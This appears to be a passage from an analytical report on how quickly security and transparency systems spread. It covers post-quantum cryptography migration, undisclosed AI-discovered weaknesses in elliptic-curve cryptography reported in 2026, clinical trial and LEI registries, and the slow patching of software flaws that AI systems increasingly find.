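Rearranging the inequality gives a deadline for the migration, Y ≤ Z − X. This resembles the earlier race condition, but with the data's secrecy period subtracted from the time available. The hospital's deadline passed two years ago. A shop that needs to protect card numbers for only two years has six years left, enough for a five-year migration.

For most signatures X is close to zero, because forging a login in 2035 doesn't change who logged in today. These signatures only need replacing before they can be broken. The main exception is equipment that relies on a built-in key for its whole working life. If a machine accepts any software update signed with an old key, and its owner can't change the key, it will stay vulnerable until it is scrapped. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes NSA guidance warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to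 lasting vulnerabilities and costly replacement.

### Key exchange spread through defaults

Cloudflare (2026) says it turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves in 2022, two years before NIST finished the standard. Site owners didn't have to do anything. A post-quantum connection also needs a browser that supports the method, and Chrome, Edge and Firefox have supported the standard version since late 2024. The browser lists the methods it supports, and the server picks one that both support. If either side supports only the old methods, the connection uses one of those and the page still loads.

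By April 2026, over 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, so the share had passed half within four years of the launch. Few browsers supported it in 2022. If the share was 1% at the end of that year, the growth rate k has averaged about 1.6 a year, compared with 0.8 to 1 for HTTPS between 2015 and 2020. If growth continued at that rate with no plateau, the share would pass 90% in spring 2027. This is a rough estimate, because the starting share is a guess and changes to default settings tend to produce jumps instead of a smooth curve.

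The new key exchange spread quickly because a few browser makers and network operators control both ends of a large share of connections, and their software updates itself. Early adopters can still connect to everyone else, and an upgraded browser and server protect the traffic between them whether or not others upgrade. This makes key exchange close to the total-effort case, in which contributions add up.

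The 65% covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from an origin server, which belongs to the website's owner or a hosting firm. A page can therefore count towards the 65% and still travel part of the way under encryption that a quantum computer could break. *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, Cloudflare's adoption tracker, separately reports the share of origin servers that support X25519MLKEM768, based on daily scans. Cloudflare can't raise that share by changing its own settings, because somebody else has to update each server.

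### Why signatures take longer

While quantum computers seemed distant, post-quantum signatures offered no benefit to justify the effort of switching. They are also much larger than current signatures. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Opening a secure connection typically involves sending five signatures, including the signed timestamps from the certificate logs, and two public keys. With ML-DSA these would total nearly 15 kilobytes, compared with less than half a kilobyte now.

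Cloudflare plans to reduce this with Merkle Tree Certificates, which it expects to support for visitors' connections by mid-2027. These certificates use the same kind of tree of fingerprints as the certificate logs. A certificate authority signs the top fingerprint for a large batch of certificates, and each website sends only the short path that proves its certificate is in the batch.

Many parties have to upgrade before any website benefits. The certificate authority needs new keys and equipment that can sign with them, browser makers have to add those keys to their trusted lists, and the website's server has to handle the new certificates. Companies also have to replace the keys that sign software updates and those that let staff and programs log in. Cloudflare expects this to take years, partly because every company depends on suppliers that must do the same.

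Even then, installing the new signatures doesn't protect anyone until software stops accepting the old ones. Suppose a bank has a post-quantum certificate, but browsers still accept old-style certificates because other websites need them. An attacker with a quantum computer can work out the private key of a certificate authority that uses elliptic curves, sign a false certificate for the bank and present it to the bank's customers. Their browsers will accept it despite the bank's new certificate. This is a downgrade attack, like the one that made path validation weak when it was only partly deployed.

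Browser makers can't reject all old certificates until nearly every website has a new one. Until then, a website could tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it, which would protect anyone who has visited before. Public certificate logs can also reveal false certificates. After turning off the old methods, companies still have to change every password and access token that passed through the vulnerable systems, in case somebody has already read them.

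Signatures are close to the weakest-link case because, as Cloudflare points out, an attacker needs only one old-style key that is still trusted. Cloudflare recommends replacing long-lived keys first because it assumes that early quantum computers will be slow and expensive, and that their owners will choose the most valuable targets. If the machines are fast, their owners might prefer to decrypt recorded traffic, which leaves no trace.

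### The deadline moves closer

Until early 2026, forecasts typically put the first quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography in 2035 or later. Then, at the end of March, Google announced a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. It withheld the method but provided a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody has a solution without revealing it.

On the same day, Oratomic, a quantum computing company, published an estimate of the hardware needed. Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine several physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Superconducting machines typically need about a thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Oratomic calculated that a machine that uses neutral atoms as qubits, which can move around and interact with many others, would need only three or four. It estimated that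 breaking P-256 would take 10,000 physical qubits. That implies roughly 3,000 logical qubits, for which a superconducting machine would need about three million physical ones.

Nobody has shown that such a machine works at this scale. But improvements in hardware, error correction and algorithms multiply each other, so sudden jumps in the forecast are likely. Cloudflare inferred from Google's new priorities that Google was worried about a break as early as 2030. If the break comes then, data sent under the old encryption in April 2026 was already exposed if it had to stay secret for more than four years.

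Google and Oratomic deliberately left out important details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had warned in late 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates for fear of helping adversaries, and Cloudflare thinks that point has passed. Defenders may therefore learn the frontier date only after it has passed.

The official and company targets became much earlier during 2026:

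| Set in | By | Target for leaving the old methods |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Google | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | 2029, including signatures |
| June 2026 | US executive order | 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important federal systems, 2035 for the rest |
| October 2026 | NIST | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 for their own systems |

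*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the June order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin give the separate dates in the table. The separate dates are probably right, because they match the federal milestones in NIST's October report, as described in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the NIST report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which means that anyone who keeps using them accepts some risk.

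From 1 January 2027, new equipment bought for US national security systems, which handle classified and military information, must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

### AI finds weaknesses in current cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

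The NSA separately told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Later that day, eight companies publicly supported the government's advice and urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Alspach, 2026, *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*).

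On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition. It also promised to bring forward its final timetable for retiring the old methods, which it had published only five weeks before. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that NIST expressed confidence only after assessing research that Anthropic had reported, and didn't address the secret discoveries. The reported research was apparently a published set of results on lattices.

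The fullest account came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in certain methods of securing internet traffic while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies agreed that they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their own migrations were several years away, but they now plan to finish them in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

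The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some independent confirmation. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

### What outsiders think the weakness is

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tries to identify the affected algorithms from the NSA's guidance. He points out that the NSA's list of methods to look for includes P-256, the signature scheme based on Curve25519, and a specialised kind of cryptography that mostly uses groups of about 256 bits, but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384. The agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware. Valsorda concludes that somebody has probably found a way for ordinary computers to attack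 256-bit elliptic curves.

The best reason for doubt is that, as Matishak and Martin report, none of the listed methods was approved for national security systems in the first place, so the NSA may have been repeating its existing rules. Other hints point towards elliptic curves but are hard to check. Soghoian cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

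Cryptographers call a method "broken" when an attack needs noticeably fewer steps than the method's designers promised. An attack on P-256 that took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128 would be a historic result, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. The published statements don't show whether the real attack is close to practical. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

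If Valsorda is right, the early start on key exchange has helped against a threat it wasn't designed for. ML-KEM would still protect connections that use X25519MLKEM768. Connections that haven't switched, and any recordings of them, would be at greater risk because Z in Mosca's inequality could be much smaller than anyone had assumed. For signatures, companies can temporarily replace elliptic-curve certificates with RSA ones, which browsers and certificate authorities already support. But Valsorda warns that this makes a system secure only once it has stopped trusting every vulnerable key.

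Hurrying is also risky. Alspach reports that many security experts think most organisations will need several years to migrate. Soghoian expects a rushed migration to take some important systems offline, and compares it to the work done before 2000 to fix computers' handling of dates, but without the years of planning and testing. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

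### How long the discovery will stay exclusive

The US government is trying to slow the spread of this knowledge. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work in this field, first access to any significant code-breaking results, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

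OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies remain free to do the same work. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies have also added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

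The likely delay is short compared with most migration plans. Anthropic's pause began in October 2026, presumably after its discovery. If rivals are three to seven months behind, as estimates of frontier lag suggest, they could find the same weaknesses between January and May 2027. That is about when OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their migrations, and roughly two years before Google's and Cloudflare's 2029 targets. However, Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, are now moving faster.

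The seven-month estimate could be too low or too high. Rivals may be further behind, because the models that found these weaknesses are unreleased. But rivals now know that the weaknesses exist and roughly where to look, which could shorten the gap. The agencies could hardly have avoided revealing this, since people need to know which algorithms are weak in order to replace them.

### Could the replacement be weakened too?

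Two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published AI-produced results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This caused some confusion, but the companies say these results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Anthropic had shared the lattice results on 16 November with several outside cryptographers, who published their view in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) report *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

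The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. The best earlier attacks take exponential time, so the work they require grows very quickly as the lattice gets larger. The new algorithm's work grows much more slowly, which makes larger keys less effective as a defence.

The new attack's running time grows more slowly, but that doesn't make it faster at the sizes people use. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(n/5) steps for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the size in the largest version of ML-KEM, the old attack takes about 2^205 steps and the new one takes 2^1000, so the new one is far slower. It becomes faster only at a size between n = 8,192 and n = 16,384.

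CIRG found the same was true of the real result. Against NIST's standards, Anthropic's attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far beyond practical reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

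Valsorda finds this reassuring, because it suggests that AI companies have been looking hard for weaknesses in ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. Anthropic itself has become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind the two standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether their improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

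CIRG still recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advises choosing the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient, and encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematical foundations.

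X25519MLKEM768 already combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method in case ML-KEM fails. But the elliptic-curve method offers much less protection if 256-bit curves are weak too. A second method based on neither lattices nor elliptic curves would be safer.

If somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM, browser makers and companies like Cloudflare could change the default key exchange again. They might do it faster than the first time if a standardised alternative were ready, although they couldn't protect traffic attackers had already recorded. Signatures would again take longer to replace, particularly in equipment that governments and companies buy over the next few years with ML-DSA built in.

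## Public registries that became compulsory: clinical trials and company identifiers

Browser makers and network operators spread post-quantum key exchange by updating their own software. A registry can't spread that way, because each entry contains facts that only the participant has, such as what a drug trial set out to measure or who owns a company. ClinicalTrials.gov is the US government's public register of medical studies, and the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. Both grew quickly when a gatekeeper made registration a condition of something participants wanted. ClinicalTrials.gov grew by 73% in under five months in 2005, and the number of LEIs nearly doubled in the six months to March 2018.

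The quality of the entries is much less impressive. In 2026, about 30% of the trials legally required to report results had not done so, and 38% of legal entity identifiers (LEIs) had lapsed.

### Why hidden trials are dangerous

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that does nothing, and by luck two seem to show a benefit. If it publishes only those two, doctors will prescribe a useless drug. The unpublished trials may also have revealed side effects. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, researchers had argued about this problem for more than thirty years. By 2005, alarm about undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx had made it a public issue.

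A trial register records each trial before anyone knows the result. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, names the treatment and the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Anyone can then see that the trial took place, ask what it found, and check whether the published paper reports the outcome chosen in advance or a more flattering one.

A 1997 US law required sponsors to register some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Library of Medicine launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Sponsors could register any other trial voluntarily, but few did. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the register held 13,153 studies on 20 May 2005. Federal agencies had registered 79% of those that tested a treatment. Companies had registered only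 77 studies outside the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) application process that the law covered.

### The journals' deadline

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members run leading medical journals, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, sponsors had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. ClinicalTrials.gov was then the only register that met the editors' criteria, which included non-profit ownership and free public access.

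Drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared extra work and harm to competition, as Bhatt (2008) recounts in *Registration of clinical trials*. Then they registered in large numbers. Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the library that runs the register, compared the trials of treatments on it before and after the deadline:

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
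|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Total | 11,025 | 19,355 |

Counting studies that only observed patients, the register gained 9,561 entries in under five months, compared with 13,153 in the previous five years. The number of company studies outside the FDA application process rose from 77 to 1,348. The law hadn't changed, and registrations peaked in the weeks around 13 September, so the journals' rule almost certainly caused most of the increase. The rule had the largest effect on universities, whose researchers depend on publication for their careers.

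Some of the peak was a backlog of trials already under way. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations on a national register in Japan also peaked around September 2005, but then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. ClinicalTrials.gov kept growing. It had 36,249 trials when Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007) published *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*, so it had added an average of at least 700 a month since October 2005, up from about 200 a month before the rush.

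These counts don't show when the register first covered half or nine tenths of all trials. Calculating that would require a complete list of the world's trials, and the register was created because no such list existed.

The journals needed to give only a year's notice because the register already existed and could accept trials from any country. They also required registration before the trial started, when the sponsor didn't know the result and wanted to keep the option of publishing. A sponsor with a disappointing result may not want to publish it, so a threat not to publish would be useless by then. The rule has less effect on a company that never planned to submit its trial to a journal.

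### Entries with little in them

Some companies registered their trials without revealing much about them. In May 2005, 91% of Merck's drug trials on the register gave a vague description such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. By October, Merck had corrected almost all of them, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11% of Pfizer's were still uninformative.

The primary outcome field was more of a problem because companies could leave it blank, and they did so for 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues read 657 of the completed entries from the ten largest companies and judged 17% too vague. A blank or vague entry shows that a trial exists, but it lets the company choose the most favourable measure afterwards.

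ICMJE (2005) had already warned that its member editors would treat a registration as inadequate if fields were missing or uninformative. Enforcing that takes more work than checking for a registration number, because an editor has to read the entry and judge it.

### Results that never arrived

A 2007 law went further and required sponsors of many trials of FDA-regulated products to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. In 2026 the FDA found that sponsors had submitted no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The share that missed the deadline is presumably higher, since this figure leaves out late results.

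On 30 March 2026, the FDA messaged more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* describes the messages as a chance to comply voluntarily. Not all the recipients had broken the law. Some apparently had valid reasons for delay, or had submitted results that were still in quality review (Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results*). If the FDA counted such trials in the 29.6%, that figure somewhat overstates non-compliance.

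The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but it rarely goes beyond the first step, a private warning called a pre-notice. It had issued 232 of these since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The next step is a formal notice of noncompliance. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight, the earliest from April 2021, and shows no fine for any of them. When campaigners petitioned the agency to do more, it agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

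Results are harder to get than registrations because the FDA has to pursue them. It has to notice that results are missing, write to the sponsor, review the reply and then decide whether to start a penalty case. The sponsor may need nothing from the agency, especially if it has abandoned the drug. By contrast, a researcher who wants to publish has to give the journal a registration number. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* mentions another sanction in the 2007 law, the withholding of federal grants. That would work more like the journals' rule, at least for universities, because they regularly need new grants.

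### Adding up exposure to one company

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the firms that had dealt with it struggled to work out how much they could lose, and regulators couldn't see who else was in danger. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) partly blames the lack of a common way to identify companies in financial data. Suppose three banks have lent to the same company and recorded it as "Acme Holdings", "Acme Hldgs Ltd" and "client 4471". A regulator who combines their records will mistake one large borrower for three smaller ones.

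An LEI is a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity, such as a company or an investment fund. A public database links it to the entity's name, address and, since 2017, its parent companies. OFR's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that private firms had tried several times over twenty years to set up a global identifier and failed. *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, says they failed because the industry couldn't agree on one scheme and the first companies to join any scheme would have gained very little. The first adopters of DNSSEC also had little to gain.

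The G20 governments backed a global identifier at their 2011 summit in Cannes and asked the FSB to design its governance. The FSB expected regulators to make the code compulsory and worried that issuers could then overcharge. It therefore proposed three layers. A committee of regulators oversees the system, a non-profit foundation called GLEIF sets common standards and publishes the data for free, and local organisations compete to issue the codes. The committee took charge in January 2013, and the foundation followed in 2014.

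Competition seems to have lowered prices. In 2016, the three largest issuers charged $160–219 for a new LEI. By 2019, companies in almost every country could get one for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less a year, according to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019).

### "No LEI, no trade"

European and American regulators first required legal entity identifiers (LEIs) in reports on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. From 3 January 2018, a much broader European rule required investment firms reporting trades to give the LEI of every client that was a legal entity. This led to the slogan "no LEI, no trade", because a firm couldn't properly serve a company that had no LEI.

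There were 482,000 LEIs at the end of March 2017 and 566,000 six months later. Issuers then created 105,525 in October, 118,195 in November and 163,059 in December, sometimes more than 10,000 in a day, bringing the total to 953,000 (GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q4 2017* (2018)). GLEIF, which runs the system, had forecast 710,000, so it underestimated the effect of the deadline. By the end of March 2018 the total was 1,123,000 (GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q1 2018* (2018)). Monthly issuance had by then fallen to 31,570, still more than four times the figure for a year earlier.

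Even so, many companies were late. Hamblin (2017), in *ESMA grants last-minute relief on LEI requirements under MiFID II*, reports that investment firms complained they couldn't get codes from all their clients in time. On 20 December the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), granted six months of relief. A firm could trade for a client without an LEI, but only if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. If a non-EU company had no LEI, trading venues that listed its securities could report their own code instead. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, had to change its reporting system to accept these trades.

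The relief resembled the 1983 ARPANET exemptions, which were also temporary and came with a commitment to convert. ESMA saw a significant rise in LEI coverage and let the relief expire on 2 July 2018, as announced in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018).

### How many companies have one

The adoption share of the LEI varies enormously with the population. The FSB's 2019 review gives these figures:

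| Population | Share identified by an LEI |
|---|---|
| Privately negotiated derivatives in most major jurisdictions, by value (reporting party) | close to 100% |
| Shares and bonds in major jurisdictions, by value | about 78% |
| Bank loans in nine EU countries, by value | 48% |
| Borrowers with those loans | 7% |
| All eligible legal entities in Canada, the EU and the US | 2–7% |

The shares by value matter most for tracking financial risk, because the failure of a small company without an LEI can't bring down a bank. But because only a small share of entities have an LEI, companies seldom find it useful for everyday purposes, such as checking a new customer's identity.

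The Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded that coverage was still below the tipping point for voluntary adoption. It also found lower adoption in places where rules asked for a legal entity identifier (LEI) only if the company already had one. The places with strict rules also tend to have the largest financial markets, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that compulsion raised adoption, though the surge in late 2017 is better evidence that it did.

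Seven years after that review, regulators still drive much of the growth in LEIs. India had about 5,000 LEIs in March 2018 and 369,000 in June 2026, more than any other country. Its central bank had told banks to require an LEI from large corporate borrowers, and companies without one can't renew or enlarge large credit lines, according to GLEIF (2024).

### Keeping the entry current

A company has to confirm its details and pay a fee every year, or its legal entity identifier (LEI) lapses. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q2 2026* (2026) counts 3.1 million "active" LEIs at the end of June 2026, but this includes lapsed ones. Only about 1.9 million (62%) were up to date. The number of "active" LEIs had almost tripled since March 2018, while the number of up-to-date ones had only doubled.

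In March 2018, 84% of codes were in good standing, but about half of all codes were less than a year old and not yet due for renewal. The renewal rate, which covers only codes that are due, gives a fairer comparison. It fell from 66% in early 2018 to 57% in the second quarter of 2026, when it was 90% in Japan and 2% in China. Cost may not be the main reason for China's low rate, since Chinese companies paid nothing for an LEI in 2019.

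A lapsed LEI still has some use because it identifies the same company. But the company may have moved, merged or changed its owner without updating the record. If it has changed its name, it may even receive a second LEI by mistake, although each company is supposed to have only one.

Companies renew their LEIs when they are required to. In 2019, ESMA found that under 1% of the LEIs in European derivatives reports had lapsed, because the companies that must file those reports must also keep their own LEIs current. The looser "no LEI, no trade" rule requires an investment firm to obtain its client's LEI, but not to ensure that the client renews it. Many of these clients are small and see no benefit in paying every year for a system that mainly helps regulators and large banks.

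### Whether anyone acts on the entries

The trial register has at least made missing results visible. Without it, the FDA couldn't have calculated that 29.6% of results were missing or written to the sponsors responsible. A doctor who looks up a drug can also see that a trial took place and has no public results, which is a reason to be wary of the results that were published. But the doctor still doesn't know what the trial found, so the defence has only partly worked.

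The US derivatives regulator uses LEIs to track each company's trades, and the European Central Bank uses them to add up different banks' loans to the same borrower. ESMA has used them to trace the links between some 900 firms when testing how clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, would cope with a crisis. These examples come mostly from the authorities' own accounts to the FSB. They show that LEIs have improved regulators' analysis, but not that a regulator has prevented a failure as a result.

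Regulators also need to know which companies belong to the same financial group, since a large group can contain thousands. In 2019, all the parent companies of the world's most important banks had LEIs, but many of their subsidiaries did not. By June 2026, nearly every entity with an LEI had answered the question about its parents. About 4% named a direct parent with an LEI, another 4% had a parent without one, and 3% kept the information private. The rest reported no parent under the system's accounting definition. If another bank like Lehman failed, regulators could quickly add up the derivatives held with each of its companies, but they might still need other records to identify those companies.

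## Finding software flaws and getting the fixes installed

Software makers and security companies identify flaws through a shared registry, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has numbered publicly known security flaws since 1999. A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw, but nobody is safer until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it.

In 2026, AI made software flaws far easier to find, but the work of fixing them and installing the fixes did not keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The volunteers and companies that maintain the software had fixed 629 of them.

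### From discovery to protection

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the program that a hospital's staff use to log in from home. The researcher tells the maker privately, because a public announcement would also inform attackers. The maker confirms the flaw and gets a CVE number for it. Its engineers write and test a fix, then release it with a public notice. The hospital's technicians then have to notice the release, check that it won't disrupt anything, and install it.

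By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the fix if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The deadline puts pressure on the software's maker to fix the flaw, and the delay after a fix gives users time to install it.

Releasing a fix helps attackers work out where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger than before. Each fix therefore starts a new race against attackers, with an adoption share of zero on the day of release. HTTPS had to spread across the web once, but tens of thousands of fixes have to spread every year, each through a different population of users.

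A fix protects whoever installs it, so there is no critical mass to reach. But an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine to get into an organisation, so protection within it is close to the weakest-link case. Many organisations also can't install a fix until a supplier provides it. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library in which Anthropic's AI found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge certificates for a bank's website. After the library's maintainers fixed it, each device maker still had to put the new version into its product and get it to customers.

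### How long installation takes

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organisations fixed flaws that attackers were already using. The flaws came from a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Days after the fix became available | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 85% |
| 60 | 47% |
| 180 | 20% |
| 365 | 8% |

Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had singled out as urgent, and between six months and a year to fix nine tenths. Progress slowed over time. The share still open halved about every three months between days 60 and 180, and about every four and a half months after that. Ordinary flaws probably stay open longer.

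Attackers were much quicker. In the same report, the median time from a flaw's publication to its mass exploitation was five days. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time between a fix's release and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers had used 97 before any fix existed. Finding such flaws earlier might prevent those first attacks, which faster installation can't do because there is no fix to install.

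The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows the harm that can result when people are slow to install a fix. Microsoft released a fix in March, and 59 days later a self-spreading program used the flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. At the pace Verizon later measured, about half of the vulnerable systems would still have lacked the fix when the attack began.

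### Products that update themselves

A single Firefox release in April 2026 included 271 fixes for flaws found by AI. Most users had to do little more than restart the browser, because Firefox downloads updates automatically. Mozilla writes and tests the fixes and controls how they reach users, so one organisation can complete nearly every step.

Firewalls and remote-access equipment, which connect an organisation's network to the internet, are harder to update. Restarting them can cut everyone off, so a technician has to schedule the work. Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in such devices during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in this kind of equipment. Devices whose makers have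 stopped supporting them may never get a fix, and those that don't will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

Automatic updates carry risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. An attacker who gets into a supplier's system can also use it to deliver malicious code, as happened in 2026 with LiteLLM, a component of many AI products. Software makers can limit the damage by sending each update to a small share of users first. A hospital may still prefer to test updates itself, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

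### The registries fall behind

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE registry under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 the contract was about to expire with no replacement. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE would stop adding new flaws after 16 April and expected damage to national databases, security tools and emergency response. CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

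The two organisations have since renegotiated the contract to remove its approaching expiry date. The money now appears to be a protected part of CISA's budget, according to Brumfield (2026), *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. Even members of the registry's board know little about the contract, according to daily.dev's summary of the story. The EU has launched its own database. Congress is considering a proposal to give the programme a firmer legal basis, but officials caution that rigid rules could stop it from adapting, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

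The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a more serious problem. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the database and adds a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE entries. Security teams use this information to decide what to fix first. NIST fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but annual submissions had grown by 263% since 2020.

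In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in critical software, among others. It moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

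The gap has probably widened since. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, or about 300 a day, while NIST averaged about 115 a day in its record year. Large companies can buy the missing details from firms such as VulnCheck. A small company that relies on the free database may not learn that a new flaw affects a product it uses.

In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical because the plan didn't settle how to identify software products consistently or provide the baseline figures needed to measure progress. In August, NIST was still asking the public how to modernise the NVD.

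### AI speeds up discovery

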